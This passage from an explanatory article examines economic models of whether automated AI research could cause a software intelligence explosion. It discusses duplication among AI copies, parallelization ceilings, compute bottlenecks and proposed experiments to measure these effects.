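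Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing the growth rate of each kind of progress by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, according to a pooled estimate based mainly on the computing power needed to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. Dividing the logarithms of the two growth factors gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

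Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

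Both central estimates are above 1, but an explosion occurs in only 49 per cent of the simulated draws. In 37 per cent, only capability improves fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency does, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither does. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because it depends on the chosen input ranges, which come from noisy historical data. The central estimate for capability, 3.45, is also less secure than it looks, because the median across the draws is 2.01.

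The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in almost none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

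The split only partly resolves the objection about weak researchers. If a new model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as higher efficiency, which means that many mediocre attempts at a task can still replace one excellent attempt. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

Tadepalli does not need a separate value for λ, because it appears in both conditions only in combination with other parameters. The data reflect whatever duplication occurred among human staff at AI laboratories, so they are more relevant than figures for corn or national productivity. But the growth rate accelerates in proportion to β times the amount by which the lower of the two returns exceeds 1, and the data do not determine β separately from λ. The estimates are therefore evidence about whether an explosion would happen, but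 not about whether it would take days or years.

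## Why economists dispute the transfer to AI copies

Forecasters who take λ from studies of human research assume that a thousand AI copies would get in each other's way about as much as a thousand people do. Economists have questioned this assumption, and some doubt that any single λ can describe both a small team and an enormous one. Others think shortages of computing power or human labour will limit AI research more than duplication does.

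### Human teams and AI copies

Copies do not become less able as their number grows, and they avoid some causes of duplication. A new human scientist needs years of education and then has to learn what colleagues have already tried. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experiment logs without any training.

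Competition causes duplication too. Bulut and Moschini (2005) report in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* that earlier work on patent races found that competing firms choose projects more alike than is best for society. A company that owns all the copies can give them different projects and has no reason to race against itself. Trammell adds that AI models, unlike human employees, will presumably not leave to start rival firms. But these advantages apply only within a company, so five companies that each run a thousand copies in secret can still make the same discovery five times.

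However, copies of one model produce similar ideas. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of current systems and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Similar thinking among AI copies reduces the benefit of parallel work most on problems where that benefit would otherwise be greatest. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that trying more approaches at once is worthwhile when any single approach is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has a blind spot and every copy will miss the solution, and that otherwise each copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of success. One copy still has a 10 per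 cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls to 45 per cent, and adding more copies can never raise it above 50 per cent.

With two copies, the blind spot lowers their joint chance only from 19 per cent to 18. A penalty that looks mild in a small trial could therefore become severe with thousands of copies. Developers may be able to reduce the problem, and Trammell expects further training will eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones. For now, easier coordination and shared biases push λ in opposite directions, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

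### A ceiling on parallel research

Trammell's main objection is to the equation itself, which implies that enough researchers can produce any pace of progress as long as λ is constant and above 0. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Yet if a fixed team would double productivity in ten years and λ is 0.5, the equation implies that a team about 280 billion times as large would do it in ten minutes.

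Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the same point about AI software in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Trammell therefore proposes that effective research is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw research effort, S. The other is a parallelization ceiling, P, which is the largest amount of simultaneous effort that current tools and organization can put to use. In the growth equation, this means replacing S with

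min(S, P)

If a laboratory suddenly had 1,000 times as many researchers, but its tools could support only 100 times as many, research would go 10 times as fast rather than 32 times, with λ at 0.5. Another million copies would not speed it up further, whereas in the logarithmic version of the model they would still help a little.

Two limits keep the ceiling finite. First, some steps in an experiment must happen in sequence. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other new technology to shorten each one. Second, the researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can plan without overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

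A laboratory can't avoid these limits by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each with only two possible values, which gives 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's technology, a device that could just store them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

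Research can raise the ceiling, however. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the robot factory's engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell also mentions Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power. The switch from people to AI could itself bring a large one-time jump in the ceiling, since copies are easier to coordinate. What matters after that is how fast the ceiling keeps rising, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

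- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds and an explosion can happen as before.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort, but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas, there is an explosion but it is slower.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

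Only small numerical differences separate these cases in Jones's equation. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, each doubling of software takes 93 per cent as long as the one before if the ceiling also doubles each time. If the ceiling is binding and rises by only 87 per cent each time, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long. If it rises by 74 per cent, every doubling takes equally long and there is no explosion. If it rises by less than that, progress slows.

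An explosion in Trammell's model therefore still requires a returns ratio above 1, but that is no longer enough. Past data may also be little help in locating the ceiling. Trammell thinks tools for dividing up work have usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, studies of human research could not have detected the ceiling, because human research seldom reached it. This makes the argument hard to refute with existing data, but it also means nobody knows whether the ceiling is at a hundred copies or a hundred million.

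A low ceiling or a strong duplication penalty need not make AI research slow, because AI researchers can also think faster than people. Forecasters argued about this in an online debate over "slow corporations", a thought experiment that compares AI companies whose researchers differ in number and speed. The automated company has 50 times as many workers as a normal one, and each works 50 times as fast. With λ at 0.4, the extra workers are worth only about a fivefold gain in speed, so most of the benefit comes from the faster work.

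One objection in that debate was that 1,000 AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. This corresponds to an exponent λ of about 0.43, so the two sides roughly agreed about duplication and disagreed about how much the speed would help. A λ of 0.4 was supposed to be about the harshest in use, but the pooled average from studies of human research is only 0.2. At that value, having 50 times as many workers helps as much as a 2.2-fold gain in speed.

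If the penalty is this strong, a laboratory should run fewer, faster copies, as far as its hardware allows. With λ at 0.4, running a fifth as many copies, each five times as fast, would make research 2.6 times as fast on the same computing power. This assumes that experiments speed up as well, which they may not.

### When something else is the limit

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who introduced λ) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the main limit is the tasks that AI cannot do or does not improve. His model has no duplication penalty, so at a given level of technology, a laboratory with twice the budget makes progress twice as fast.

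The limit arises because research consists of many tasks that depend on each other. If AI analyses data a million times faster but people still have to run laboratory experiments, the experiments determine the pace. A parameter sets how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones mostly uses a value of −1, at which the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

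At present, about a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and buildings, and the rest on people. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. The gain comes in two equal parts. The machine tasks no longer take any time, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, and the money they used to cost pays for 1.5 times as much human work. The limit rises as machines take over human tasks:

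| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, no matter how intelligent it is or how many copies there are. These limits rest on the optimistic assumption that telescopes and centrifuges improve as much as AI does. If AI can perform only half of the machine tasks, the first limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

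The value of −1 is the estimate for the median field in a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study looked at differences between the people in research teams, so applying its result to machines is another extrapolation. Benjamin Jones supports this application with an example from economics. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

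This argument is strongest while people still do a large share of the work. The models of a software intelligence explosion mostly start from AI that can do a researcher's whole job, so human tasks no longer hold it back. Computing power for experiments still could. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this limit with an equation that keeps it separate from duplication:

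dA/dt = δ F(K, L)^λ A^(1−β)

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and F combines them into one research input. If K and L both double, F doubles, so if progress at that moment less than doubles, the shortfall is due to λ. How much F rises when only L doubles depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

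Researchers can sometimes save computing power by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is above 1, they can do this well enough that the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps F, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress then accelerates indefinitely only if β is below 0, which would mean that even a human team of fixed size made progress at an ever faster rate. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

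To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. σ is above 1 if a laboratory responds to a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing relative to wages by raising computing power per employee by more than 1 per cent. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing power.

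They then assumed, in a second version, that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of possible large experiments never changed. The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When they used another method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. In *The Economics of Recursive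 Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A σ below 1 can still allow a large speed-up. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

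Ho and Whitfill calculate an intermediate case in which σ is exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI laboratories goes to computing. In this case, the research input grows with the number of researchers raised to the power of one-third, so 1,000 times as many researchers increase it only tenfold. This divides the returns ratio by three and puts all of their central estimates of it below 1.

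If we count only researchers, this shortage of computing power looks the same as a λ of one-third, even if no researchers repeat each other's work. More chips would relieve the shortage and better coordination would reduce duplicated work among copies, but neither would solve the other problem. The distinction also affects what forecasters can infer from the human estimates. A study that measures only labour may report a low λ because laboratories lacked equipment, and a company with plenty of chips would not have that problem.

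### Measuring λ on AI agents

Unlike human scientists, AI agents can restart the same project repeatedly from the same point. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat work or make the group harder to coordinate. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much research on such tools can raise that size.

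Starting every group from the same software removes much, but not all, of the effect of β. A larger group gets further in the time allowed and so reaches harder ideas, which makes the estimate of λ too low. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same milestone would avoid this, because every group would work through the same range of difficulty. If one agent needs 100 hours for a given improvement and 100 agents need 10 hours, λ is 0.5. If going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves no further time, the group has reached its ceiling.

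The experimenters would also have to decide how much computing power each group gets. If the total is the same for every group, they would measure the combined effect of duplicated work and scarce computing power. If the total grows in proportion to the number of agents, they would mostly measure duplicated work and the time taken by steps that must be done in sequence.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing the inputs inside real AI companies by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour as a cheaper option. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both, though the answers would only be informed guesses. In the equation that Whitfill and Wu use, the answer for doubling both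 determines λ. If managers expect 1.7 times the progress from doubling both but only 1.2 times from doubling researchers, λ is about 0.75, and the difference between the two estimates is due to a lack of computing power.

Companies may already have better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Economists need this kind of sudden increase to separate λ from β. But other things changed along with the number of copies, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI laboratories spend on running models for research.

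A single success by a large group of agents cannot settle the question. Suppose that 10,000 AI agents solve a hard mathematical problem in 100 hours. One agent working alone would have needed about 114 years if λ is 1, about 14 months if λ is 0.5, and about 26 days if λ is 0.2. All three values fit the result equally well. To tell them apart, the laboratory would have to test groups of other sizes on the same problem, using models that have not seen the solution. It would also have to run each group size several times, because luck affects any single run.
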